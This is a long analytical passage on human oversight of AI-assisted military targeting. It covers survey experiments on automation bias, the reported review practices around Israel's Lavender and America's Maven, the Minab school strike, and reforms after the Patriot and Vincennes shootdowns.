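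If the evidence is on the screen and the deadline is long enough, a veto can involve as much judgment as an approval. An officer who examines a track for 40 seconds and lets the machine fire has made a decision, while one who presses "approve" after two seconds may not have. A log of button presses would give the opposite impression, because only the second officer pressed anything. Armed forces could better assess whether operators are exercising judgment by measuring how long they look, what data they open and how often they refuse false targets planted in an exercise.

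One compromise is to use exception for fast threats and consent for everything else. Patriot batteries did something like this in April 2003, when they were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles. The weakness is that the software determines which tracks count as fast threats. In Hawley's account of the F/A-18 shootdown, the software reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, so the fast procedure applied and the interceptor hit Lieutenant White's jet.

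## Survey experiments: how soldiers and cadets respond to AI targeting advice

Requiring an operator's approval prevents a wrongful shot only if operators sometimes refuse. Several research teams have recently used survey experiments to study when soldiers refuse. Each respondent judges a hypothetical case, such as whether an aircraft is friendly or whether to approve a strike, and receives advice. The researchers randomly vary whether they tell respondents the advice comes from an algorithm or a human analyst and keep the rest of the wording the same, so a consistent difference in decisions must be due to the stated source.

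Some of these surveys also ask for a judgment before the advice arrives, to see whether it changes anyone's mind.

### Nine thousand people identify aircraft

The largest survey covered 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked each person to identify ten aircraft as belonging to their own country's military or an adversary's. Respondents had a guide to the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had seven or ten seconds to identify each aircraft, and part or all of one or more of these features were hidden.

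Participants then usually received a recommendation, which was right or wrong at random, and could keep or change their answer. The survey described the algorithm or analyst either as having had "extensive testing and training" or as still undergoing it.

Horowitz and Kahn expected people who knew a little about AI to rely on it most. They scored each respondent's background in AI from quiz answers, familiarity and experience. Their model predicted that people with the lowest scores would change their answer after AI advice 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with middling scores and 16% for those with the highest. They interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge of a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

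The curve measures how often people switched, however, and a switch is an error only if the advice was wrong. The drop at the high end could mean that knowledgeable people resisted bad advice, or that they resisted all advice. A graph in the appendix helps to separate the two. Among respondents who had done badly in practice, the share of switches that ended in the right answer rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as background in AI increased. That suggests knowledge helped people choose which advice to take, though there were few people at the high end, and only 25 of the 9,000 answered both quiz questions correctly.

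The respondents were also poor at the task, getting 53% of the practice aircraft right on average, when guessing would have got 50%. Much of the switching may have been sensible, because a person who is nearly guessing has good reason to accept advice from a system that has supposedly been tested extensively. Horowitz and Kahn defended their use of the public by arguing that there was no reason to expect trained personnel to do this task differently, but their next study provided one.

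### West Point cadets

In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point took the same test. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets got 77% of the practice aircraft right, compared with 52% for the comparison group.

The researchers measured automation bias in the easier rounds, where people could check the aircraft against the guide, by counting how often respondents switched to a wrong answer that the AI had recommended. This happened in 3.9% of the cadets' trials and 9.0% of the public's. After adjusting for age, sex, practice score, background in AI and trust in AI, they reported rates of 8.3% for the cadets and 18.2% for the public.

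The adjustment is not what raised them. The first pair of percentages uses every easy trial with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right and nobody could have followed wrong advice. The second pair uses only trials with wrong advice, which were about half of the total:

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Easy trials with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Trials with wrong advice (about half) | 258 | 796 |
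| Times respondents switched to the wrong answer | 20 | 143 |
| Share of all these trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Share of trials with wrong advice | About 8% | About 18% |
| Share after adjustment | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The higher figures are more useful because they estimate how often people follow wrong advice when they get it. On either measure, cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public.

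The true gap between cadets and the public may be wider, because wrong advice can mislead only people whose first answer was right, and cadets were probably right more often. If both groups were as accurate in the real rounds as in practice, cadets who were right at first abandoned their answer after wrong advice about 10% of the time, and members of the public about 35%. But the cadets' result is based on only 20 errors, and the 95% confidence interval for their adjusted rate is 4.4% to 12.1%.

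### Why the cadets did better

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training in AI caused the difference between cadets and the public, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. People were not randomly assigned to attend West Point. The cadets were all at an American academy, while the public sample came from nine countries, and the model did not adjust for country. Cadets also took the survey for a small amount of course credit after an email from the course director, which may have made them more attentive than members of an online panel.

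One of the study's results counts against AI training as the explanation. Cadets scored much higher than the public on AI background, but after controlling for group, neither that score nor the practice score predicted who followed wrong advice. The model included only 870 trials, so it could have missed a modest effect, but the evidence does not show which part of being a cadet helped.

The two groups also answered three years apart, the public in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and the cadets in 2025. Kahn and colleagues reply that identifying an aircraft requires no knowledge of technology, that the average person's understanding of AI had probably changed little, and that the cadets' training matters more than the date. The first point is right about people's ability to do the task, but it doesn't address their willingness to believe a machine. The researchers also attribute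 some of the cadets' higher AI scores to greater exposure to AI tools since 2022. A new public sample from 2025 would have shown whether the date mattered.

In Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026), Horowitz called the cadets' training "probably not representative of the average military right now", but he thought the results suggested that such training could work elsewhere. This hypothesis is reasonable, though the article's headline presents it as a finding.

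Cadets did respond to how the survey described the adviser. They switched 8.5% of the time when it was described as well tested and 4.6% when it was not, while the public hardly distinguished between the two. (The paper's summary table gives overall switching rates about twice as high as those in its text, so the contrast is more dependable than the exact figures.) Kahn and colleagues regard this as calibrated trust, and the cadets were certainly paying attention to the right kind of information. But the "tested" adviser was no more accurate than the untested one. Both were right about half the time, no better than chance on a two-way choice, and respondents got no feedback after the practice rounds that could have shown them this. The survey therefore measured how people respond to a claim about reliability, not whether they can notice that the claim is false, which is the skill Patriot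 crews needed in 2003.

### The 45% "aversion" rate

Kahn and colleagues also report that algorithm aversion was far more common than automation bias, occurring in 44.4% of trials among cadets and 45.1% among the public. Because of how the researchers counted aversion, these figures do not show that either group rejected good advice nearly half the time.

The study defined following advice as switching to match it and counted any failure to follow correct advice as aversion. If a cadet correctly identified a friendly aircraft, received AI advice that agreed, and kept the answer, the study would count this as aversion because the cadet had not switched. The paper describes a filter that keeps only advice contradicting the first answer, but the totals of 516 and 1,592 match the number of all easy trials with AI advice.

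The counts themselves show how large the problem is. Cadets received right advice in about 258 trials, and the study recorded 229 cases of aversion. If their first answers were right 77% of the time, as in practice, only

258 × 0.23 ≈ 59

of those trials gave them any wrong answer to correct. At least 170 of the 229 cases would then be cadets who already agreed with the machine. The real rounds were harder than practice, but even if only 60% of first answers were right, more than half of the cases would be agreement.

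A respondent who identified every aircraft correctly and never switched answers would score 0% for bias and about 50% for aversion, as would one who guessed every time and ignored all advice. The reported aversion score of 45% is close to that maximum because people in both groups seldom switched.

The finding that the two groups were equally averse is therefore unreliable, and so is the finding that aversion was more common than bias. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the algorithm from confidence in one's own answer, but that caveat does not cover the cases in which there was nothing to reject. The survey recorded everyone's first answer, so the researchers could fix the problem by recounting only the trials in which correct advice contradicted that answer.

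The paper's historical example of aversion is also unreliable, because it repeats the mistaken claim that Aegis had identified Iran Air Flight 655 as a civilian airliner.

### Israeli personnel and hypothetical strikes

Better evidence of reluctance comes from *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky. They built a replica of an AI decision-support system used in military targeting and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion", especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage, meaning harm to civilians and their property.

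According to Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the AI system. The gap disappeared when participants saw more detail. The team found no evidence of automation bias. Neither the study's abstract nor Shereshevsky's essay gives the size of the gap, so it is hard to know how much it would matter in practice.

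This study has two clear advantages over the aircraft surveys. The participants were military personnel from a country that had been using such systems in war, and the decision resembled one that some of them might face. The researchers don't appear to have designed it to find aversion. *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, a University of Haifa project page that describes the experiment as still to come, gives reasons for expecting people either to defer to the machine or to prefer human assessments.

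The result is good evidence that soldiers do not automatically prefer a machine's recommendation to a person's, but weaker evidence about whether they trust the machine too much. Suppose that 40 of every 100 proposed strikes would pass a careful review, and that participants approve 70 when a human officer proposes them and 60 when the machine does. They clearly prefer the human's proposals, but they still approve at least 20 of the machine's strikes that they should refuse. They are relying too much on both sources, and more on the human.

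The gap in approval rates might equally reflect good judgment. If human officers' recommendations are more reliable, approving fewer of the machine's is calibrated trust rather than aversion. Researchers would need cases with a known right answer to tell the two apart, because approval rates alone don't measure accuracy. A hypothetical strike on a person whose role is uncertain may have no right answer.

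The effect of the extra detail is similarly ambiguous. According to a commenter on Schneier's post who had read the paper, both experiments compared AI with human analysts, and the second added three pieces of source data to each case. These data resemble the status displays that protected people from wrong recommendations in older laboratory studies. People who can see the underlying evidence have less need to judge a recommendation by who made it, so it makes sense that the label mattered less.

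But a smaller gap does not show that people made better decisions. Three convincing details attached to a wrong target could raise trust without exposing the mistake, as explanations often did in Romeo and Conti's review. The abstract describes the resulting judgments as more thoughtful, which researchers could test by planting a flaw in the source data and counting how many participants refuse the strike. If the researchers did not randomly assign people between the two experiments, differences between the groups could also explain part of the change.

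The same reader reported that men, political conservatives and people with a stronger desire for revenge approved more strikes. If so, approval depends partly on factors other than whether a machine or a person recommended the strike.

### What officers say they would trust

Paul Lushenko's 2025 study of the US military used another design, a conjoint experiment, in which respondents see descriptions of imaginary systems that differ in several features at once, such as the level of human oversight. Because the features vary at random, researchers can estimate how much each one raises or lowers trust. The method works well for finding out which safeguards officers want, and it can test many combinations that no army has built.

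According to Kahn and colleagues, this study and an earlier one of cadets found that people trust AI in theory but have a "conservative understanding" of its appropriate use and oversight. Brookings' *Trust but verify*, which presents experimental results on American troops, similarly concludes that their willingness to work with AI depends on technical, operational and oversight considerations. It also cites 2017 work by Jacquelyn Schneider and Julia Macdonald in which soldiers preferred crewed aircraft to drones when troops on the ground were under fire. Drone operators disputed that finding, but it fits the Israeli result that people become warier of machines as the stakes rise.

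The trust officers say they have in a hypothetical system can be a poor guide to how they would act. The West Point cadets scored slightly higher than the public on general trust in AI, but they followed its wrong advice less often. They were also less likely to believe that AI is more accurate than people.

### From a questionnaire to a shift

None of these surveys tests for errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because a machine gave no alert. Such errors could not occur in the aircraft task because respondents could reconsider only after receiving advice, a limitation Kahn and colleagues acknowledge. Testing for them would require a long watch in which the system misses a real threat.

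The surveys also make it unusually easy to resist the machine's mistakes. The aircraft task imposed short deadlines, but it lasted only ten rounds, and the whole survey took cadets a median of 12 minutes. As in the laboratory experiments, participants had not seen months of correct recommendations or been ordered to trust the system. Kahn and colleagues reply that if procedures required soldiers to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warranted, the fault would lie with the organization's leaders and not with a biased operator. They propose team experiments to study this. The distinction is fair, and it also makes the Patriot shootdowns hard to classify, but a wrongful strike harms people in either case.

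Asking participants about a strike may itself make them more likely to refuse. People generally blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, so a participant who doubts the machine can choose the less blameworthy option by declining. The Patriot crews were under pressure to fire, so reluctance to attack on a machine's advice doesn't imply reluctance to fire in self-defense.

Simulations can resemble soldiers' work more closely than surveys do. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Do AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* describes a project that put participants in realistic scenarios involving lethal force and recorded what they did. The results suggested that people sometimes fail to consider an AI's data at all. A survey that displays the recommendation above the answer buttons would probably miss this failure, which is different from rejecting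 the data. However, the pilot study was loosely controlled and recommended more rigorous experiments. The Centre's follow-up returned to a choice experiment with a questionnaire afterwards.

Shereshevsky cautions that his team's result comes from a single study with clear limits. He mainly objects that legal scholars assume, without testing it, that soldiers will approve whatever a machine recommends. He is right about that, and his study makes it hard to treat deference as inevitable. Another commenter on Schneier's post wondered whether participants behaved differently because researchers were watching, given reports that reviewers in Gaza approved some targets in as little as 20 seconds. The survey and those reports could both be accurate, since a survey respondent has no queue of targets waiting and no commander asking for more.

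## Human review of AI target recommendations at high volume

In a real campaign, a reviewer may have thousands of AI recommendations waiting, with more arriving all the time. Most public evidence about these reviews comes from journalists and unnamed officials, and mainly concerns Israel's war in Gaza and the American war with Iran.

### From data to a target

According to *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a modern military decision-support system takes in and organizes many kinds of data, produces information suited to each user's job, lets users build their own displays, shares the same picture with other units, and automates steps such as sending a formatted order.

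In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe a hypothetical example in which analysts ask an AI system to find and rank targets in an area. The system combines intercepted calls, satellite images of hidden vehicles and civilians' social media posts about troop movements. It returns a ranked list with a confidence level, sources and an estimate of civilian harm for each target. An analyst picks a target and asks for ways to strike it, and the system matches available aircraft to bombs. When the target prepares to move, the analyst asks for options that use only aircraft already nearby. The new option has a larger blast, so an officer, the commander and a military lawyer weigh the extra risk to civilians against the chance that the target escapes.

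People can stop the strike at several points in this example. But once the first analyst has accepted the target, later reviewers discuss timing and blast radius, and are unlikely to check again whether the target is actually a family's truck.

Targeting buildings and bases is usually a slower process. According to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), American analysts select these "deliberate" targets in advance. US Central Command keeps a list of them built up over decades. Military lawyers scrutinize the list, and reviewers look at the targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike.

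### The Gospel and Lavender

Israel's best-known systems are the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), which identifies buildings and facilities to bomb, and Lavender, which marks people. In 2023 the Israeli magazine +972 reported that the Gospel generated targets "almost automatically", according to The Conversation. A third system, Where's Daddy?, reportedly alerts the military when someone Lavender has marked returns home.

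Nearly everything the public knows about Lavender comes from one investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham. Local Call and its sister publication +972 published it on 3 April 2024 and shared the accounts with the Guardian (Fortune, 2024). Unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told Abraham that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people as potential targets and was wrong about 10% of the time. Nover's *Israel's lethal AI* repeats these figures.

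According to a passage of the investigation reprinted by Longreads (2024), the army gave officers sweeping approval early in the war to adopt Lavender's lists, without requiring them to check why the machine had chosen a person or to look at the raw intelligence. One source described people as a "rubber stamp" and recalled normally spending about "20 seconds" on each target, just to make sure it was a man. The 20-second figure is one officer's recollection of a habit, though people often quote it as if it had been measured across the whole army.

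The error rate is somewhat better supported. According to Ynet, the sources said that an intelligence unit checked a random sample of Lavender's predictions and found 90% of them accurate, and that the army then approved extensive use. An officer quoted in the same article said superiors constantly pressed for more targets.

The Israeli military rejected the account. In a statement quoted by The Washington Times (2024), it said that it does not use an AI system "that identifies terrorist operatives". It called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence. In a longer reply, published in The Guardian as *Israel Defence Forces' response to claims about use of 'Lavender' AI database* (2024), the military added that analysts must examine each target independently.

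*Expedient or Reckless?* (Elliott, 2024) tries to reconcile the two accounts, which conflict less than they seem to. A database of suspects becomes a target list if officers treat it as one. The army could also have had a directive requiring independent examination while some officers spent only 20 seconds on it. The remaining dispute is over whether anyone else examined the same person before the bombing, and how common the 20-second check was. A quick final check would matter little if another analyst had already spent an hour on the file.

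According to RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, nobody can fully test the claims about Israel's use of AI unless the military opens its systems, but the evidence suggests that Israel used AI more for speed than for accuracy. Human Rights Watch (2024) argues that four of the military's digital tools rely on faulty data and inexact approximations. Giving reviewers more time would not fix that problem if they were reading the same faulty data.

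### What 37,000 reviews would take

Taking the reported figures at face value, 37,000 checks of 20 seconds each come to

37,000 × 20 ÷ 3,600 ≈ 206 hours.

At 10 minutes each, they come to about 6,170 hours. The table shows what that means for teams working eight hours a day:

| Time per name | Total | Ten reviewers | 100 reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 206 hours | 2.6 days | 2 hours |
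| 10 minutes | 6,170 hours | 77 days | 8 days |
| 1 hour | 37,000 hours | 463 days | 46 days |

A hundred reviewers could have given every name ten minutes in eight working days, so the length of the list doesn't explain a 20-second check in an army with a large intelligence service. There may have been other reasons, such as a shortage of people who could read the files or a demand to approve each name as soon as it appeared, but commanders at least partly control these.

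If 10% of the 37,000 names on the list were wrong, a reviewer who caught half of the 3,700 errors would still approve 1,850 wrong names. If that reviewer also approved all 33,300 correct names, about 5% of the approved targets would be wrong.

It is generous to assume that checking whether the target is male would catch half the errors, because half of the wrongly marked people would have to be women or girls. If only one in ten were, the check would catch 370 errors and miss 3,330.

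Longer reviews could prevent many wrong approvals. Suppose a 20-second check catches one error in ten and a 10-minute check catches half. With these invented rates, the longer check would take about 5,960 more hours and stop 1,480 more wrong approvals, which is about four hours of an analyst's time for each person taken off the list. More time would not help a reviewer whose file contains nothing that contradicts the machine's recommendation.

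The 10% figure is also uncertain. If the unit checked 300 names and found 30 wrong, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 7% to 14%, or roughly 2,600 to 5,100 people. The figure also depends on what the checkers counted as correct. If they accepted people with only loose ties to an armed group, the share of people who were not lawful targets would be higher than 10%.

An average can also hide the worst part of a list. Suppose the software ranks its 37,000 names by confidence, and only 3% of the top 17,000 are wrong. That accounts for 510 of the 3,700 errors, so the other 20,000 names contain 3,190, and

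3,190 ÷ 20,000 ≈ 16%

of them are wrong. A commander who asks for more targets gets them from the bottom of the list. An officer who has been told that the system is 90% accurate would trust those names too much, for the same reason that an officer near a coast would trust track labels too much after hearing only their overall accuracy.

### Maven and the war with Iran

The American equivalent is the Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir. Albergotti reports that it lets staff plan a strike by clicking and dragging in a single program, and can suggest targets and help rank ways of hitting them. It also uses large language models such as Anthropic's Claude, which summarizes documents. Olson (2026), in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that Central Command used Claude for intelligence assessments and target identification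 in Iran.

The US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps first tried Maven in 2020, and the test did not go especially well. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that by 2022 a team of 20 could do targeting work that had taken 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In March 2026 the Pentagon made Maven a "program of record", a status meant to secure its funding.

The effect of removing the other 1,980 people depends on what they used to do, which the comparison of head counts doesn't show. If they mostly retyped coordinates from one system into another, no judgment was lost and there may be fewer typing errors. If some of them looked at each target and occasionally objected, the process lost a check.

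Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, in which Maven correctly identified objects about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven was correct less than 30% of the time. These figures measure object identification in imagery, and the software has changed since, so they are a poor guide to the quality of its recommendations in 2026.

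The war with Iran began on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month. Senior officials cited in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (Hudson, 2026), a commentary, cites Reuters in stating that Maven supported almost all of some 13,500 American strikes. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, wrote in March that people would always make the final decision on what to shoot, but that AI could reduce processes that once took hours or days to seconds.

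Attacking a thousand targets in a day means attacking one every 86 seconds on average. This rate does not directly measure review time, because analysts had prepared many of the targets long before. Still, giving each target one fresh 10-minute review would take 167 hours, or an eight-hour day for 21 people. That is about the size of the entire 20-person team that the Army presents as a model of efficiency.

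### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, at least one American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Counts of the dead range from 156 (O'Connor) to 182 (Iranian state media), and most of those killed were children. Many people immediately blamed AI.

By 11 March, a preliminary military investigation had found the United States responsible, according to The New York Times (2026). The school building had once been part of the naval base next door and was fenced off from it between 2013 and 2016. Central Command officers had drawn up the target coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data. The Washington Post (2026) reported that the school was on an American target list, although satellite images showed changes at the site.

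A letter from 25 senators, published by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026), summarizes press accounts of the inquiry, which describe several chances to catch the mistake. As early as 2019, an analyst noted that the site seemed to have become a school, but entered the remark in a digital tool that was not connected to the authoritative targeting database. Others reviewed the site several more times in the following years, but nobody updated the database.

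The software also seems to have warned people. In *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, Cohen cites unnamed sources who said that senior commanders, for the sake of "expediency", bypassed warnings that intelligence on potential targets was badly out of date. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that these warnings were built into the platform staff used to develop targets.

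If that is right, this part of the failure is the reverse of automation bias, because people overrode a correct machine output. It is more like operators learning to discount alarms, particularly if a large share of the old target list carried the same warning. Nobody has said publicly how many targets did. In a hurried campaign, people could easily dismiss a warning that appeared on every third target, but rechecking a fixed building takes little effort, so the commanders would have little excuse even if false alarms were common.

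The role of AI in the strike remains unsettled. Albergotti's sources, former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign, blamed the analysts who build target lists and said AI had not caused the error. They said that AI mostly helps find unknown or moving targets, while this was a fixed site already on a list. O'Connor, writing in November, mentions media reports of "over-reliance on AI" but does not say what anyone relied on it for. Maven supported nearly all the strikes, but that does not show that it selected this target.

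Albergotti also argues that AI would probably not have made this mistake, since comparing images could have revealed the new walls and entrance, and even an internet search turned up the school. This seems too generous to AI, because the comparison helps only if someone orders it, and it is unclear whether anyone did. A system that started from the old database entry could have passed the error on faster.

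AP (2026) noted that there was still no final accounting more than 120 days after the strike, and O'Connor reports that the Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. *UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026) quotes a UN fact-finding mission's September finding that there were reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. Anzalone reports that the mission rejected the idea that the school was hit by accident during an attack on the base. The mission's conclusion and the American preliminary finding both imply that the missile hit the building it was aimed at, but neither establishes what any software recommended.

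### Deference, orders and volume

Critics of these systems often run together three claims that need different evidence.

One possible explanation is that reviewers defer to the machine, which is automation bias in the ordinary sense. The "rubber stamp" remark is weak evidence for this, because an officer who is ordered to confirm only that a target is male, and does so in 20 seconds, may still have grave doubts about Lavender. Shereshevsky and his colleagues found no automation bias in their experiment with Israeli personnel, though those participants were not working through a queue of targets. A better test would be to plant known errors in real queues and compare how often reviewers catch them when they believe a machine nominated the target and when they believe a person did.

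Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, warns that having a person oversee a machine does not by itself prevent overreliance. She also notes that intervening can make things worse. F/A-18 pilots, for example, keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch because the flight computer handles it more safely. The Navy can count failed launches and knows how good that computer is. Reviewers of a target list would need a comparable record before they could justify not intervening.

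Another claim is that commanders set loose thresholds and short review times. In the Lavender case, this claim has more support than the claim that reviewers deferred to the system. If the sources are right, before any review began, superiors had accepted a known error rate of about 10%, waived the check of raw intelligence, widened a practice previously limited to senior operatives, and pressed for more names. As in the Patriot case, where the Army had trained crews to trust the system, it is hard to tell bias from obedience. Training reviewers to be more skeptical would accomplish little if they were ordered to work in 20 seconds. The evidence still comes from a handful of unnamed officers, and the Israeli military denies their account.

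The last argument, which Shereshevsky developed with the legal scholar Yuval Shany, is that volume itself erodes restraint, even if every target is lawful and every review is careful. The laws of war never require an army to attack every lawful target, and armies have always left many alone, for moral or practical reasons or because they could not find them all. Shereshevsky writes that a human-led process might identify 100 targets in a year, while an AI system could generate 50 a day. At that rate, the system would generate 18,250 a year.

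Suppose each strike is expected to kill one civilian, and lawyers correctly judge this proportionate every time. Even if every target were correctly identified, 100 strikes would kill about 100 civilians and 18,250 strikes would kill about 18,250. Reviewers could not prevent these deaths by catching errors, because no errors would have caused them.

Shereshevsky acknowledges that his argument is theoretical and asks whether armies in a bitter urban war would have destroyed as much without the software. Bombing campaigns flattened cities long before AI, which is a reason to doubt the argument. The Iran war provides weak evidence for it. According to an Axios report that O'Connor cites, Cooper had told Washington by July that the list of targets in Iran "had been mostly exhausted", which suggests that the military left few listed targets alone. But the military could also have exhausted the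 list because it was short, and the report does not give the number of targets that commanders chose to spare.

Shany and Shereshevsky suggest tightening the rule on proportionality for strikes that use such systems, for instance by allowing these strikes only against high-value targets. It would be difficult to decide what counts as high-value, and a defender might respond by placing more of its forces among civilians.

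### Options that never appear

Talbert (2026), in *The Triage Trap*, argues that these systems can also do harm before human review begins. Talbert, a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, describes a commander who sees a single highlighted building on a screen while aircraft run low on fuel. The software has already discarded other candidate targets and other interpretations of the data. The commander can approve or reject what is shown but can't weigh alternatives the software left out. Rosen and Anderson-Samways make much the same point, writing that these systems "structure the decision space before the human enters it".

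Talbert insists that this is not automation bias, which he defines as giving the wrong weight to options a person can see. Under the broader definition, it overlaps with an error of omission. In one training exercise he describes, software monitoring hotel cameras lost track of a man who left by a side door with his head down. The software ranked that camera's footage low, so nobody looked at it until another sensor suggested that the man had left. An analyst then rewound the footage and recognized his walk.

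The example shows that filtering can hide important information and that a second source can reveal it. Talbert offers it only as an illustration, and he still needs to show that software narrows choices more than the staff it replaces. Junior officers have always decided which targets to show a general, and they discard options without recording why. Software might improve on this, since a designer can make it display the runner-up, the strongest contrary evidence and the option of not striking. The danger is greatest when a system quickly shows one answer and the commander doesn't know how many candidates it rejected.

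Talbert contrasts Patriot with the situation he fears from AI. He describes Patriot crews as able to see the relevant alternatives but giving them too little weight. This description fits the F/A-18 shootdown better than the Tornado case, in which the Patriot crew never saw the wider air picture and so was closer to the situation Talbert fears.

### What carries over from air defense

Planned strikes differ from missile defense mainly in the time available for review. A Patriot crew had between ten seconds and a minute, while seven years passed between the analyst's note about the school and the strike. Withholding approval is also much safer in a planned strike, because a building will still be there tomorrow, whereas a crew that waits may die if the missile is real. A rushed review is therefore harder to justify in planned strikes. Talbert makes the same distinction, accepting machine speed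 in missile defense but not in deliberate strikes. Lavender falls somewhere in between, because a person can leave the house before anyone finishes checking.

Fear and the noise of battle explain less here than they did on *Vincennes*. Scenario fulfillment in the strict sense also seems less likely, since a reviewer can look at a satellite image twice. Reviewers may still discount contrary evidence, as did the intelligence analysts who grew more confident when given balanced evidence.

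Repeated checks can be as misleading on paper as over a headset. Suppose four reviewers in turn each catch half of the 3,700 wrong names. If they work from separate evidence, the number that survive is

3,700 × ½ × ½ × ½ × ½ ≈ 231.

If all four checks rely on the same database entry, the later ones will tend to miss what the first one missed, and close to 1,850 errors could get through. The repeated reviews of the Minab site may have relied on a single entry in this way. The best evidence was in another tool, much as a good transponder reply on *Gettysburg* reportedly never reached the captain.

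The base rate of correct targets is much higher than in air defense because a target list has already been filtered. If nine names in ten are correct, a reviewer is right to expect the next one to be correct too. At 20 seconds each, the reviewer sees 180 names an hour, of which 18 are wrong and look much like the rest. The reviewer would reach Bainbridge's half-hour limit on effective attention after 90 names.

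The most serious gap may be the lack of feedback to reviewers. Alpha Battery's soldiers had seen false missile tracks and knew that the software produced them, but a reviewer who approves a strike may never hear who was in the building. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the State and Defense Departments on civilian harm, told O'Connor that a force that doesn't assess its AI-supported operations can't tell whether its tools are making things better or worse. After Minab, analysts completed two stages of the standard damage assessment within a week. By early July, according to Cohen's sources, the Pentagon had still not ordered the third stage, which examines all the relevant intelligence. One official said that the separate investigation was meant to replace it. But Central Command had shared the investigators' findings with only a handful of officers, while other commanders were still choosing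 targets in Iran.

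## Reforms: what was changed after the incidents and whether it worked

The American armed forces made or proposed changes after each of the shootdowns of 1988, 2003 and 2024, but they have published very little about whether crews then made fewer mistakes. The Patriot changes came closest to being tested, because crews later met similar problems in trials of new software, and the results were discouraging. The public evidence on the Navy's changes is mostly recommendations, spending and announcements. Three small laboratory trials give better evidence that particular remedies can work.

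### After *Vincennes*

Three recommendations from 1988, each addressing a specific error, were for the Navy to show altitude on the large screens, make the IFF range gate follow whichever track the operator had selected, and train crews among civil air traffic. The moving gate was probably the most useful, because a gate that followed the airliner would probably never have picked up the military reply that seemed to confirm an F-14.

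It is much harder to establish which of these the Navy adopted. In 1996 the TADMUS researchers were still testing an altitude plot as a new feature, so the standard displays apparently still lacked a good equivalent eight years after the shootdown. The Navy doesn't seem to have published any comparison of crews with and without the changes.

Training among airliners can also make a crew too sure that an approaching aircraft is harmless, as *Stark*'s crew was before missiles hit the ship. A crew that practices with fifty airliners for every attacker will learn to expect an airliner. A good exercise would include attackers that look innocent as well as airliners that look threatening, and instructors would score crews on both kinds of mistake.

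### After the Patriot shootdowns

The first Patriot reform was to keep launchers on standby after the Tornado shootdown. It failed within ten days, when a battery shot down the F/A-18. Standby was supposed to allow a second check before any launch, but apparently nobody had to examine the track before ordering the launchers to ready.

The Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, then withdrew their authority to fire, even in self-defense. Hawley writes that this effectively took Patriot out of the fight, because a ballistic missile often arrives before permission to fire does. No Patriot fired again during the invasion, and Iraq launched no more ballistic missiles. If it had, many soldiers on the ground could have died because of a rule meant to protect friendly pilots. Similar restrictions were still in force in 2017.

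In October 2004, the Army's human-factors team recommended two slower reforms to General Vane: redefining the operators' job so that their oversight is real, and making the people who run the air battle more expert. *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006) repeats both recommendations. It defines "positive human control" as a firing decision that comes from conscious problem solving and not from automation bias, so a crew can press every button correctly without having positive control.

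The Defense Science Board wanted training with "confusing and complex scenarios that contain unbriefed surprises". An instructor might, for example, show a track marked with a missile symbol but moving at a jet's speed along a route used by returning aircraft, then review what each operator looked at before the crew fired or held fire.

Hawley and colleagues wanted to keep routine practice because they thought crews needed a solid grounding in normal operations before they could learn to cope with machine errors. They criticized training that favored free play over deliberate practice with feedback. They also predicted that short courses, frequent job changes, the air defense branch's traditional teaching methods, and soldiers' weak motivation to develop as specialists would get in the way.

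Eleven years later, Hawley described a partial reform. The Army had accepted that Patriot is sometimes wrong, which he considered perhaps the most important change. It had added oversight to the chain of firing decisions. Trainees practiced incidents like those of 2003 and learned to query the system about how it had classified a track. But courses were not much longer, the Army had added most of the new material to old curricula, and soldiers still left the job before they became truly proficient. The Army had not implemented the new training approach his team had recommended.

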